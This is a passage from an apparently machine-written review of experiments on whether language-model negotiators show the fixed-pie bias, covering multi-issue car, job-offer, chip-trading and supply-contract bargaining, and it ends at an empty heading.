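Researchers can ask a modern language model what it thinks the other side wants, or read the reasoning it writes before each offer. They can also tell it the other side's priorities and see whether its deals improve, which is the most useful test of the fixed-pie bias. If a model misses trades because it has a false belief about the other side, correct information should fix the problem. In the models researchers have tested most closely, the information fixed only part of it. Some newer models use the information to take a larger share of a smaller total.

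*Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (Kwon, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) gave an early sign that models can identify a partner's priorities but fail to use them. The study gave models transcripts of human negotiations, including the campsite dialogues, and asked for the partner's priorities. GPT-4 did best, and its answers improved as it read more of the conversation. Smaller open models such as Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B mostly did no better than always giving the most common answer. But when the models had to write the next message, they struggled to use what the partner had revealed. For example, one camper said they were good at making fires and could give up all the wood, and the models ignored this in their counter-offers.

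### Buying a car with ten terms

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated car purchase to test separately whether models know the other side's priorities and whether they use that knowledge. A buyer and a seller had to agree on ten terms: price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories. For each negotiation, the experimenters randomly drew private weights for both sides. The buyer always wanted a lower price and the seller a higher one, but the importance of price to each side varied. The two might want the same interior or different ones. The differences in weights left plenty of room for logrolling.

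The experiment had 100 negotiations in each of four conditions: neither side, only the buyer, only the seller, or both sides received a list of the other side's preferences, sorted into critical, important and flexible. Both agents ran on Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, and the experimenters then repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026.

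The prompts nearly described logrolling. They told every agent to concede flexible items in order to win critical ones. They also instructed informed agents to treat the other side's critical items as leverage, and never to concede something the other side valued without getting something in return.

Each side's score runs from 0, its walk-away point, to 1, its ideal deal. The walk-away point was the worst contract the rules allowed, so nearly any deal was better than none. The results for Qwen3-235B were:

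| Who had the other side's list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Together | Talks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Giving the seller a list of the buyer's priorities raised the buyer's score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. With DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016. In both models the buyer's gain is well outside the statistical noise but the seller's loss is not, so the safer conclusion is that the list did not help the seller.

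These averages exclude failed negotiations, which changes the result for Qwen3-235B. If failures count as zero, informing the seller barely changes the buyer's average (0.57 before, 0.56 after) and lowers the seller's from 0.39 to 0.31. Extra failures therefore offset the buyer's apparent gain. With DeepSeek-R1, the failure rate hardly changed, so the buyer did gain overall.

### Concessions without a return

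Cosentino and colleagues measured the agents' beliefs by having a language model read the reasoning each agent wrote before its offers and list what the agent thought the other side wanted. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most heavily weighted preferences and got the direction right. Informed buyers' accuracy passed 70% by the middle of the talks, while informed sellers improved more slowly. Even uninformed agents guessed better than chance.

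In one negotiation, an informed buyer correctly noted before any offer that the seller wanted a higher price, preferred sedans and liked annual service. It added that the seller cared little about the trade-in or the down payment, "so those are areas I can push on".

Two further measures track what an agent did with such beliefs from one offer to the next. The first is its concession toward the other side:

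*c* = the sum, over every item the agent's reasoning mentions, of max(0, *d* × Δ)

Here *d* is +1 if the agent thinks the other side wants more of the item and −1 if it thinks the other side wants less. Δ is the change in the agent's offer on that item, on a scale where the full permitted range is 1. The second measure is the agent's own gain:

*g* = the average, over the agent's own top priorities, of *s* × Δ

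where *s* is +1 if the agent wants more of the item and −1 if it wants less.

Suppose a seller cares most about a high price, a high down payment and a low trade-in value, and believes the buyer wants a lower price. It cuts its price from $40,000 to $37,000. The permitted range is $25,000 to $55,000, so Δ is −3/30 = −0.1 and the seller's concession is (−1) × (−0.1) = 0.1. If nothing else in the offer changes, the seller's own gain is −0.1 ÷ 3, or about −0.03, so it has given something away. If it also raises the down payment from 20% to 25% in the same offer, an increase of a fifth of the permitted range, its own gain is (−0.1 + 0.2) ÷ 3, or about +0.03, so it has made a trade.

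When the agents made a concession, their own gain on that turn was typically close to zero or negative. Sellers tended to move towards whatever they thought the buyer wanted. Qwen3-235B buyers tended to hold back, while DeepSeek-R1 buyers were also accommodating. With Qwen3-235B, when only one side had the list of the other's priorities, that side usually got less in return for its concessions than the uninformed side did.

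Own gain is a crude measure. It counts every top priority equally, so a small loss on the most important item cancels out a small gain on the third. It is also calculated one offer at a time, so it leaves out any favour the other side returns in its next message. But the finished deals support the same conclusion. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the item. The average price differed by less than $1,000 depending on which side conceded the model or interior, so sellers seem to have gained little, if anything, on price by conceding. The price closely followed the first figure either side named.

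The experimenters then tried to force the trades by making both agents write down, before every offer, one item to concede, one item to demand in return, and a package in the form "I'll give them this if they give me that". Among informed agents using Qwen3-235B, failed talks rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15% down payment for a $7,000 trade-in. The seller replied that it could include the accessories but needed the trade-in back at $5,000. Each package was a sensible trade by itself, but the seller's package cancelled the trade the buyer had just proposed.

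In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate a series of 20 projects, each of which needed four votes out of five. One agent secretly wanted every project to fail. After each game, the others scored how much they trusted each agent and carried the scores into the next game. In the main setting, by the fifth game, agents running on Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments. But having the scores did not reliably produce more agreements, even though every game contained a deal that all four honest agents could accept.

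When the prompt also explained how to use the scores in proposals and votes, agreement among the Grok agents was 9 to 23 percentage points higher than among agents without scores. To test whether the guidance worked by producing better scores, Sarker and colleagues gave guided agents the scores that unguided Grok agents had formed. In the games with a single hard bargainer, agreement was still 16.5 to 30.5 points higher than among the unguided agents. Random scores with the same guidance produced no reliable gain. So the unguided agents had already formed useful scores but were not acting on them.

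The guidance made no reliable difference to the Gemini agents, so a prompt that helps one model may not help another. Spotting a saboteur is also a different skill from working out what somebody wants. Voting guidance may have helped where the trading template did not because a yes-or-no vote is simpler than a package of ten terms that the other side can rearrange.

### How much a false belief could explain

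The informed agents in the car negotiations could see the other side's priorities and often wrote them down correctly, so it would be wrong to diagnose them with the fixed-pie bias. The deals alone might well suggest that bias, because the two sides missed gains that both could have had.

Cosentino and colleagues used the two sides' scores to measure how far each deal was from the nearest Pareto-efficient one. Giving both sides the lists cut the average distance by about a third, from 0.084 to 0.053 with Qwen3-235B and from 0.109 to 0.074 with DeepSeek-R1. Ignorance and false beliefs about priorities might therefore together account for about a third of the shortfall, since the other two thirds persisted when both sides were informed. The estimate is loose because the lists gave broad categories without exact weights, and because informed agents also received bargaining advice.

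It is harder to tell whether the uninformed agents had the fixed-pie bias. They guessed better than chance, but biased agents could do that too. A buyer who assumes the seller wants the opposite of what it wants will correctly conclude that the seller wants a higher price. The accuracy score also does not show whether the agents' wrong guesses tended to match their own priorities.

A more general objection is that the reasoning a model writes may not drive its offers. A model could copy the seller's priorities from its prompt into its reasoning and then choose its next offer some other way, perhaps by imitating how people haggle. If so, the written beliefs are poor evidence of what the model was acting on.

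This is a serious problem for the claim that the agents understood each other. It weakens the main result less, because the experimenters decided who received the list. Adding the list changed the deals without helping the seller, so the information must have affected the offers somehow. That conclusion doesn't depend on interpreting the agents' reasoning. The offers may still have followed a fixed-pie habit that correct information did not change. A person who knows better but still bargains as if every gain were a loss for the other side would look much the same to an observer.

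*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a design that does not rely on written reasoning. Models haggle over a price with a simulated opponent whose reservation value, urgency and style the experimenters know. In the first version, the model has to infer these from the conversation. In the second it receives the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign, and in the third it receives the true values. The gap between the first two versions measures how much the model loses through poor inference, and the gap between the third and the best possible play measures how much it loses by misusing correct information. With only a price to negotiate, the two sides cannot trade concessions across issues, but the same comparison would work for the job offer, with the recruiter's table of points as the hidden information.

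### Guessing from one's own priorities

No published study appears to have asked language models to estimate the other side's payoffs before talks begin, as Thompson and Hastie did with people. In the nearest equivalent, *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked afterwards. They ran 160 negotiations over job offers and supplier contracts, using two families of models that the paper does not name. Each negotiation had five issues: two suitable for trading, one on which the two sides' interests directly conflicted, one that mattered little, and one on which both sides wanted the same thing.

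The experimenters then froze the transcripts and gave a model the transcript and one side's points table. They asked it for the other side's weights on all five issues, its top priority, its reservation value and any issue on which the two sides agreed. This task is close to filling in a blank copy of the recruiter's table. The model named the other side's top priority correctly 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for a random guess.

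The next experiment directly tested whether the model was guessing from its own preferences. It read the same transcripts as an outsider, but now had its own private points table for deals of this kind. In one version the table matched the weights of the negotiator the model was judging, and in the other it reversed them. Because the transcripts didn't change, a reader relying only on the evidence would give the same answer both times. The model named the negotiator's top priority correctly 66.6% of the time with the matching table and 51.6% with the opposite one.

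That 15-point gap is the best evidence so far that language models can have something like the fixed-pie bias. The model partly assumed that the negotiator shared its priorities, which is how Bottom and Paese explain the bias in people. But even with a misleading table, the model was right more than twice as often as chance, so it was mostly following the conversation and using its own preferences to fill the gaps.

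Li and colleagues also found a clear counterpart to the incompatibility error. The model identified the issue on which the two sides agreed only 36.9% of the time when asked. The negotiators failed to settle on the term that both wanted in 76.6% of deals, about as often as if they had picked at random among the deals that both sides would accept (75.2%). Allowing the agents to misrepresent their priorities made little difference to the value they lost overall, so deception is not the main reason for these poor deals.

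Better knowledge of the other side went with somewhat better results on the shared issue. The half of the pairs with more accurate estimates settled on the best term for that issue 26.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for the other half. But the more accurate half still lost 20.0% of the total available value, almost as much as the other half's 21.3%. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the car purchase, where knowing more solved only a small part of the problem.

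One model answered all the questions about beliefs, so another might project its own priorities onto the other side more or less. The timing of the questions also matters, because people often drop the fixed-pie belief early in the talks. A model that still relies on its own table to judge the other side's priorities after reading a whole conversation might rely on it more before anyone has spoken, or it might assume nothing about those priorities.

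Studies that track models' estimates during negotiations have found mixed evidence on whether more accurate estimates lead to better results. According to *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, earlier work by Davidson and colleagues showed that models bargaining over a rent can predict the other party's payoffs. In *Game-theoretic LLM* (2024), models narrowed down the other side's valuations over the rounds, yet Anthropic's Opus model got the best negotiation results with imprecise estimates. By contrast, *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) reports more agreements when a statistical method estimated the parties' preferences from both their offers and what they said than when a language model guessed those preferences directly.

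### What newer models do with exact values

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on recent models. It tested ten, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In its trading game, two copies of the same model exchange units of two goods. Each agent holds more of the good that the other prefers. Some agents knew only their own values, some also knew which good the other side preferred, and some knew the other side's exact values.

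Given only the ranking, GPT-6 Sol achieved 97.7% of the maximum total gain and GPT-5.1 achieved 97.2%. So these models can trade on known priorities, at least when there are two goods and the right exchange is obvious. Other models did worse even in this simple game. The table shows several models' results in this game and in an auction that the same researchers ran.

| Setting | Model | Share of possible gains with rankings | With exact values |
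|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

More information helped the models that had been missing trades, but it hurt some of the models that had been finding them. A constructed example that follows the trading game's rules shows how information can hurt. Agent A has three spare apples, worth 5 points each to A and 55 to B. Agent B has three spare pears, worth 45 each to B and 95 to A. If they swap all three apples for all three pears, A gains 270 points and B gains 30, for a total of 300. But if B knows A's exact values, it can see that A would still profit from giving three apples for a single pear. In that deal B gains 120,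 four times as much as before, but A gains only 80, so the total falls to 200.

(B has a fair complaint about the first deal, which gives A nine tenths of the gains. With no money to even things out, the biggest total can come with a very lopsided split.)

Erdogan and colleagues counted counter-offers that raised the proposer's own gain while lowering the total. In markets where the second agent had the better opportunity to make such offers, exact values raised GPT-6 Sol's count from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum total, and the first agent's fell by 22.5%. With Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, one side also gained less than the other lost.

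This is nearly the opposite of the car purchase, where informed sellers gave things away. An agent that works out how little the other side will accept is not mistaken about the other side's priorities. Yet the two sides together still get less than they could have, as two people with the fixed-pie bias would. A poor joint outcome can therefore come from a false belief, weak bargaining, or overly aggressive bargaining.

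The auction gave no opportunity to trade one issue for another, because three buyers and three sellers each named one price, once, for a single item. When they knew everyone's exact values and costs, sellers from every model set prices further above their costs, and buyers from every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below what the item was worth to them. Many bids then fell short of the asking prices, and deals that would have suited both sides did not happen.

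None of these findings depends on what the models wrote in their reasoning. Erdogan and colleagues compared the best offer either side made during the talks with the pair's final deal. If a pair settles for a worse deal after one side has made a very good offer, failure to find the trade cannot be the reason. When pairs running on Grok 4.7 bargained over a single price with exact information, their best offers came closer to an even split than before, but their final agreements were much more lopsided.

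A further test, run on four models, added a third copy of the model as a mediator. The mediator was told to propose the trade that maximised the total, and the two negotiators could only accept or refuse. With exact values, it came close to the maximum on the same markets where direct negotiators did better with rankings alone. The models could evidently find the best exchange when told to look for it. But adding a mediator also changed how the talks worked, so the change of goal does not fully explain the difference.

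With ten goods to trade, all ten models made better proposals when given exact values instead of a ranking. Nine also reached better deals, while GPT-6 Sol's deals barely changed. GPT-5.1's share of the possible gains rose from 63.8% to 80.4%. A ranking makes the right swap obvious when there are two goods, but when there are ten, it is hard to tell from a ranking how many units of one good are worth giving up for another. The car purchase also had ten terms, and its informed agents received only a sorted list, so some of the trades they missed may have been too hard to find. A rerun with exact weights and a current model would show how many.

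## How much joint surplus models find, compared with people

In the closest comparison so far, two copies of GPT-5 negotiating a job offer found more of the available joint surplus than pairs of business students did, while two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 found less. In other experiments, models captured from under half to nearly all of the possible gains. Much of that range comes from differences between the bargaining problems. A low figure can also have causes other than the fixed-pie bias.

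### A job offer for students and models

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used SnyderMed, an exercise adapted from business-school negotiation courses. A recruiter and a candidate negotiate terms such as salary, bonuses, start date, location, job assignment and vacation. Their interests conflict on some issues and align on others. Each side sees only its own payoffs and reservation value. They can exchange up to six rounds of messages.

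The human benchmark comes from 23 pairs of MBA students at the end of a negotiation course, who captured 87.4% of the maximum joint surplus on average. The researchers began with 326 candidate models and dropped those that ran unreliably, agreed to a deal when none was possible, or failed to complete SnyderMed in every trial run. The final pool of 13 models includes some newer releases. Each model negotiated with a copy of itself 20 times.

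GPT-5 captured 96.0% of the joint surplus, Gemini 3 Pro 95.3% and Grok 4 94.3%, each reliably more than the students. Six models captured reliably less than the students, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 75.4%. The other four, including GPT-5.2 at 92.4%, were statistically indistinguishable from the students. The students had just finished a course on this kind of problem, so untrained people might well have lost more than an eighth of the surplus.

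Claude Opus 4.5's deals were also unusually similar. The margin of error on its average implies a standard deviation of roughly 2.5 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for the students. Random arithmetic errors would probably make the results vary more. The model lost about a fifth of the surplus every time, which suggests a consistent habit, perhaps of accepting the same compromise on the same issues. A fixed-pie belief could explain this, but so could a preference for meeting in the middle.

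### Missing beliefs or missing plans

Zhu and colleagues then gave the models a harness, meaning extra software that makes a model work through set steps before it replies. It has two parts, and the other side sees the output of neither:

1. A tracker summarises the offers so far and rates how much the other side seems to care about each issue (high, medium or low), noting whether the other side said so or the model is guessing.
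2. A planner reads those notes and sets a goal, tactics and a draft offer for the next message. Its instructions describe logrolling.

The table shows the average share of the maximum joint surplus for eight of the models. The averages cover only negotiations that ended in an agreement the researchers could verify, so the number of such agreements matters too.

| Model | Without the harness | Verified deals out of 20 | With the harness | Verified deals out of 20 |
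|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 19 | 97.0% | 19 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 19 | 94.1% | 18 |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 19 | 96.2% | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 84.2% | 18 | 93.4% | 18 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 81.4% | 16 | 89.1% | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 18 | 89.5% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 19 | 90.3% | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 20 | 86.0% | 12 |

The last six models in the table improved reliably with the harness, while GPT-5 had little room to improve. None of the 13 models did reliably worse than the students when using the harness.

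Some of the improvement disappears if negotiations without a verified deal count as zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash then falls from 75% to 52% and Grok 3 from 81% to 72%, while GPT-4.1 stays at 72%. Claude Opus 4.5 still rises, from 76% to 90%, and so do Grok 4.1 Fast and ERNIE 4.5. This count may be too harsh, because a deal can fail verification just because the two sides recorded its terms differently. Even so, the harness helped Claude Opus 4.5 much more clearly than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

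The researchers also tested 12 of the models with the tracker alone to separate the effects of the two parts. They measured each improvement as the probability that a randomly chosen deal with help beats a randomly chosen deal without it, minus the probability of the reverse. Zero means no difference, and 1 means every deal with help was better. Asterisks mark statistically significant improvements.

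| Model | Tracker only | Tracker and planner |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.10 | 0.71* |
| Grok 3 | 0.22 | 0.78* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.24 | 0.65* |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.46* | 0.56* |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.88* | 0.77* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.54* | 0.17 |

For Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, writing down the other side's priorities made little difference until the planner told the model to trade on them. This fits the car negotiations, where models could know the other side's priorities without trading on them. Grok 4.1 Fast needed only the notes, which suggests that it had been losing track of what the other side wanted, or of the offers themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with the notes alone than with notes and a plan.

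The tracker's notes are the model's own estimates, so a model with the fixed-pie bias could write that false belief into them. But the planner used the same kind of notes and still produced much better deals, so either the notes were good enough or the planner's results didn't depend on them. Testing the planner alone would have shown which explanation is right, but Zhu and colleagues did not do this.

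Arithmetic errors explain the losses poorly. In two other multi-issue exercises, the researchers checked how often each model calculated its payoff correctly. Grok 3 did so only about 15% of the time with or without the harness, yet in SnyderMed the harness raised its deals to 96.2% of the maximum. The reasoning model o4-mini-high calculated correctly 95.8% of the time without the harness, but captured only 78.0% of the surplus in SnyderMed. A negotiator can apparently find a good trade by knowing roughly what matters to each side, even if it can't add up the points accurately.

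### Finding surplus and claiming it

The students also negotiated against GPT-5. In Main Street, a student sold a small property to the model and they negotiated only the price. GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the surplus over 68 sessions. In Hire Talent, a job negotiation similar to SnyderMed, the students took an average of 53.8% over 40 sessions, which was not reliably different from half. GPT-5 had the harness in all the Hire Talent sessions, and the students had just received extra coaching on trading across issues.

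These percentages measure how the two sides divided the surplus, and a large share of a poor deal can be worth less than a small share of a good one. The distinction matters for comparing models as well. Zhu and colleagues had every model negotiate against every other, and estimated a skill score θ for each from the shares it obtained. Leaving out the corrections for role and for who spoke first, the expected share of model 1 against model 2 is:

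share = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ₁ − θ₂))

In Hire Talent without the harness, Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 0.68. GPT-5 scored 0.46 and o4-mini-high scored −0.67. By the formula, Claude Opus 4.5 would get about 55% of the surplus against GPT-5 and 79% against o4-mini-high, though its lead over GPT-5 is within the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.5 was thus at or near the top when it competed for a share, even though it lost a fifth of the joint surplus when it bargained with a copy of itself. When every model had the harness, it dropped to eighth, although the harness had improved the deals it made with its copy.

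Ranking agents by their share of the surplus could therefore lead a firm to choose one that wins its negotiations but misses gains available to both sides. Yale University has since announced an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, examining which model comes out ahead and why. According to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), Yale named neither the models nor the winner in its announcement.

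In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues measured both total value and how it was divided. Nine model variants and several simpler programs bargained over sets of items that each side valued differently. The study then treated the choice of negotiator as a game, in which an equilibrium is a mix of negotiators from which nobody would gain by switching. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o offered the best balance of total value and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A simple program that bargained tough and never adapted exposed weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Testing a model only against copies of itself would miss this kind of weakness, because a model that concedes too much to a stubborn opponent may never face one.

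### Trading chips without talking

Negotiators who can't talk have a harder time finding trades. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put 216 people into groups of three and gave each player ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for each of the other colours. Players took turns proposing to swap chips of one colour for another, and the other two accepted or refused. Each player made three proposals per game. People played two games and were paid their gains from one of them.

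The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with groups made up entirely of GPT-4o agents, Gemini 1.5 Pro agents or Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents were programs written for this game. They ruled out possible values for the other players after every acceptance or refusal, and proposed the swap with the highest expected profit. For each game, the researchers calculated the largest total gain that left nobody worse off than at the start.

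With three colours, people captured 59% of that maximum and GPT-4o captured 62%, a negligible difference. Across the two-, three- and four-colour versions, the Bayesian agents reached 74% to 80% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 42% to 45%. Every type of player did worse as the number of colours rose. Even perfect players would fall short of 100%, because the maximum is calculated as if everybody's values were known.

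People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. People tended to offer as many chips as they asked for, which looks fair but can rule out trades that benefit both sides. Suppose Ann values blue chips at $0.20, Ben values them at $0.45, and both value green chips at $0.50. If Ann trades one blue chip for one of Ben's green chips, she gains $0.30 and he loses $0.05, so he refuses. If she instead gives two blue chips for one green, she gains $0.10 and he gains $0.40.

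The models often offered several chips for one, sometimes as many as five, and kept little profit or took a loss. Other models usually accepted. These early swaps used up chips that the players could have traded on better terms later. Qian and colleagues suggest that caution, a dislike of unequal outcomes and training on cooperative dialogues may explain the generosity.

A version of the fixed-pie bias would also fit part of the pattern. If an agent values blue chips at $0.10 and assumes everyone else does too, it will expect to give five of them for a green chip worth $0.50, and so make no profit. The offers alone are not enough to distinguish this mistake from plain agreeableness, and neither explanation requires the agent to offer swaps at a loss.

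The researchers also tested a version of each model that wrote several proposals and then chose among them. It did not do substantially better, unlike the harness in PieArena, whose planner had explicit instructions on what to trade. Extra options are probably of little use to a model that judges them by how likely the other parties are to accept.

### A contract with an easy answer

Models come much closer to the maximum joint surplus in a supply contract negotiation from *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026). A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They negotiate the number of units and the total price. Only the buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40. They exchange messages and offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

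The buyer's profit is its expected revenue minus the payment, and the seller's is the payment minus the production cost. When the two are added, the payment cancels out:

joint surplus = 60 × expected sales − 30 × quantity ordered

The surplus therefore depends only on the quantity. An extra unit is worth ordering if it has at least an even chance of selling, so with demand symmetric around its average, the best order is 80 units when demand is high and 40 when it is low. If demand follows a bell curve with the study's standard deviation of 10, an order of 60 captures about 83% of the possible surplus when demand is high and 62% when it is low. Sellers who made the first offer proposed 60.5 units on average, a sensible guess for someone who doesn't know the demand. Buyers who went first proposed an average of 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, already close to the best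 orders.

There is little logrolling to discover here, since one term sets the total and the other divides it. The contract mainly tests whether the buyer lets its real demand show, and whether both sides can do the sums. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations in all. In the main part, nine models from three companies each bargained with copies of themselves:

| Tier | Models | Share of maximum surplus | After the cost of delay | Deals that lost one side money |
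|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Middle | GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |

The averages rise steadily from tier to tier, but the tiers overlap a lot. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a baseline model, captured 98.7%, the same as the flagship Qwen3-Max and slightly more than GPT-5.2. GPT-4o-mini (84.6%) and Qwen2.5-14B (89.8%) pulled the baseline average down. They are the oldest models in the study and the only two that don't reason before they answer, so it is hard to tell whether age or lack of reasoning explains their results. They also agreed to most of the loss-making contracts, despite instructions to refuse them.

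On average, the nine models lost 4.6% of the maximum surplus. Poor terms in otherwise sensible contracts accounted for 2.9 percentage points of that, failed talks for 1.1 and loss-making contracts for 0.6. Nearly 99% of negotiations ended in agreement.

For the fourth column, Liang and Xu told the agents that each extra round would shrink the value of a deal, by 10% for a patient negotiator and by up to 60% for an impatient one. In theory, rational players would need 1.25 rounds on average, but the models took 2.98. Flagship models took the longest, at 3.25 rounds, and their advantage disappeared when delay reduced the value of a deal. Qwen3-Max fell to 50.8%, the lowest of all nine models. Real agents can exchange messages in seconds, so these losses are best read as a stress test of how the models handle a known penalty for delay.

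Mixing models made little difference to the joint surplus when GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro bargained with each other (98.7% captured). It mattered more for Qwen3-Max, which captured 98.7% with a copy of itself and over 98% when it bought from either of the other two models. When it sold, the share fell to 91.9% with GPT-5.2 and 94.0% with Gemini 3 Pro. Testing a model against a copy of itself can therefore overstate how well it will do with a different model.

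### Good offers that nobody accepts

Strong models usually reach a deal. In a benchmark of more than 110 tasks, described in the blog post *llms better sellers than buyers*, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 reached a deal every time, while nearly half of the negotiations by the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B ran out of time. Even capable models can fail to reach a deal when they negotiate against a real clock.

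Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of GPT-5.1-chat-latest agents negotiate a hiring contract within four, five or six minutes. The contract included some issues on which both sides wanted the same thing and others suited to logrolling. Each message used up time as if spoken at 150 words a minute, and the agents knew this. Agents told the time limit only at the start reached a deal in 4% of negotiations, compared with 32% for agents who were also told the time remaining with every message.

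The same model closed 98% to 100% of deals when talks were limited by number of messages instead of time, even when the limit was five. Its messages in the timed talks averaged 93 words, or about 37 seconds each, so even four minutes left room for six of them. The agents had time to settle but evidently did not track how much was left.

Their offers were about as good with the countdown as without it. First offers averaged 20,088 points for the two sides combined without the countdown and 20,046 with it. The final averages were slightly lower, at 19,476 and 19,454. These may not cover the same negotiations as the first offers, since most talks failed, but they give no sign that the agents discovered further trades as they talked. Reporting only the surplus from all 300 negotiations would make these agents look far worse at finding trades than they were.

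### Whether stronger models lose less

Gemini 2.5 Flash captured 75.4% of the surplus in the SnyderMed job offer and 98.7% in the supply contract. GPT-5.2 captured 92.4% and 98.2%. Since the models are the same, the gap must come from the tasks. A job offer has many terms, and each side has to work out which matter to the other. In the supply contract, the best quantity follows from one fact the buyer already knows. Players in the chip game can't ask questions, which helps explain why even the Bayesian agents reached only 80%.

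Within a single task, later models tend to lose less of the joint surplus, with clear exceptions. In SnyderMed, GPT-4.1 lost 19.5% and GPT-5 lost 4.0%, but the newer GPT-5.2 lost 7.6%. Claude Opus 4.5 lost slightly more than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 (17.8%), and Grok 4.1 Fast lost far more than Grok 4. General ability is evidently not enough to prevent these losses, and how a company trains its models to behave may matter as much. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and those that captured 96% or more of the surplus had little room to improve.

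There are still few direct comparisons with people. GPT-4o matched people when bargaining over chips and GPT-5 beat them on the job offer, but one comparison used online strangers who couldn't talk and the other used trained students who could. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen studies of bargaining and other strategic games, in which models were generally fairer than people, more cooperative or closer to what game theory predicts. Too few of the studies' abstracts give the size of the difference to combine the results.

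Laboratory agents get an exact table of what their own side wants, which agents in real use often lack. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Claude agents then traded the books on their behalf. When asked which of two books their person would prefer, the agents agreed with the person 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented, which better beliefs about the other side would not have fixed.

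## First offers and anchoring

When two language models haggle, the opening price usually predicts the final price well. Researchers often attribute this to the human anchoring bias, in which the first number mentioned pulls the final agreement towards it, but there are several other possible explanations, and few of the experiments distinguish between them. Anchoring is also relevant to the fixed-pie question because negotiators who focus on one number may never look for a trade.

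### How first offers work on people

*First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) reports three experiments on bargaining between buyers and sellers. Whichever side made the first offer got the better outcome, and first offers strongly predicted final prices. The advantage disappeared when the other side focused on information that contradicted the offer.

Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues describe two main explanations for anchoring in *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*. People may start from the number they have heard, adjust it until it seems plausible, and stop too soon. Or the number may bring to mind facts that fit it. For example, a buyer who sees a house listed at $750,000 may think of its large garden and oak floors.

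Their meta-analysis covers 90 studies and 16,334 people. The size of the first offer correlated with the value of the agreement at 0.62, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Negotiators who made ambitious first offers got better terms than those who made moderate ones, but their talks failed more often and the other side was less satisfied. The literature shows signs of publication bias, and the advantage of going first disappeared under some corrections for it.

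The correlation was 0.67 when the two sides' interests were strictly opposed and 0.42 when some issues allowed a trade or a shared preference. A first offer therefore has less influence when there is more to negotiate, though it may do more harm. If the recruiter in the job offer opens with a low salary and the candidate answers with a high one, they may spend the whole conversation closing that gap, then split the difference on the start date and miss the trade. *Winning a battle but losing the war* suggests that an aggressive first offer may also make the other side less willing to use integrative tactics, though this is a conjecture. In Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations, the opening price predicted the final price better than the two sides' weights did, as one would expect if the agents treated price as a separate contest.

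### Measuring the pull of a first number

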